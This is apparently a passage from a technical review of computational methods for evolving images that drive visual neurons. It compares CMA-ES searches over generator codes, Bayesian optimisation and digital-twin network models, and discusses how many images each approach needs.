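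In tests on 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet50, the images evolved by CMA-ES activated the units 34% less than the reference on average, but their pixels were further from the reference than two ImageNet photographs typically are from each other. The average activation and distance both levelled off during the runs, so CMA-ES can make progress on this task within 25,000 images. The tests included no other optimiser, so we can't tell whether CMA-ES was the best choice.

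Tausani and colleagues also used different settings from the benchmark, with a generator for layer fc7 instead of fc6, a starting step size of 1.0 instead of 3.0, and up to eight times as many images. When the goal was to change the pixels, 63% of the searches reached the limit of 500 rounds before most of their images activated the unit as strongly as the best ImageNet photograph. Showing 25,000 images at four per second would take 104 minutes even without breaks, and the experimenter would first have to evolve the reference. Tausani and colleagues showed that the method works with recordings from only a small sample of the units in a layer, but left tests on living neurons to future work.

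Tausani and colleagues also avoided newer generators, such as large GANs and diffusion models (which create images by removing noise step by step), because these tend to produce photorealistic scenes. They expect such generators to add complex details that cells in early and middle visual areas don't encode. A generator that makes better-looking pictures may therefore be a worse tool for studying these cells, whichever optimiser searches its codes.

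### Fitting a model of the neuron

None of the image comparisons includes Bayesian optimisation, a common choice when only a few measurements are practical. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then uses the model to predict the response to each untested stimulus and estimate the uncertainty of that prediction. It next tests a stimulus with a high predicted response, a high uncertainty or a good combination of the two. The search among 576 motion patterns in larval zebrafish used this method.

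Image codes are harder to model with Bayesian optimisation. The usual version assumes that nearby stimuli produce similar responses, but the distance between two random codes from a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions averages about 90.5, with a standard deviation of only 1. Nearly every untested code is therefore about equally far from every tested one, which gives the model little basis for ranking them. Measuring distance by how much the image changes, or searching only a few dozen of the strongest directions, would make the method more practical.

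A more established alternative is to fit an artificial network, often called a digital twin, to the neuron's responses and use its gradient to design images. Tausani and colleagues describe such work in monkeys and mice, including searches for different images that activate the same neuron.

A fair comparison with CMA-ES must count the images used to fit the twin. If fitting takes 2,500 of a session's 3,000 presentations, 500 remain for testing the twin's designs, and CMA-ES should get all 3,000 for its search.

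The result could also depend on how many neurons the laboratory wants to study. At 3,000 images per neuron, separate CMA-ES searches for 100 neurons would take 300,000 images. If the electrodes record all 100 neurons at once, a single set of images can provide the data to fit a model of each one. Tausani and colleagues suggest running parallel searches on neurons that respond to different parts of the visual field, with each search changing its own part of the image. This would reduce the total number of images, but neurons with overlapping receptive fields would still need a shared search or separate searches run one after another.
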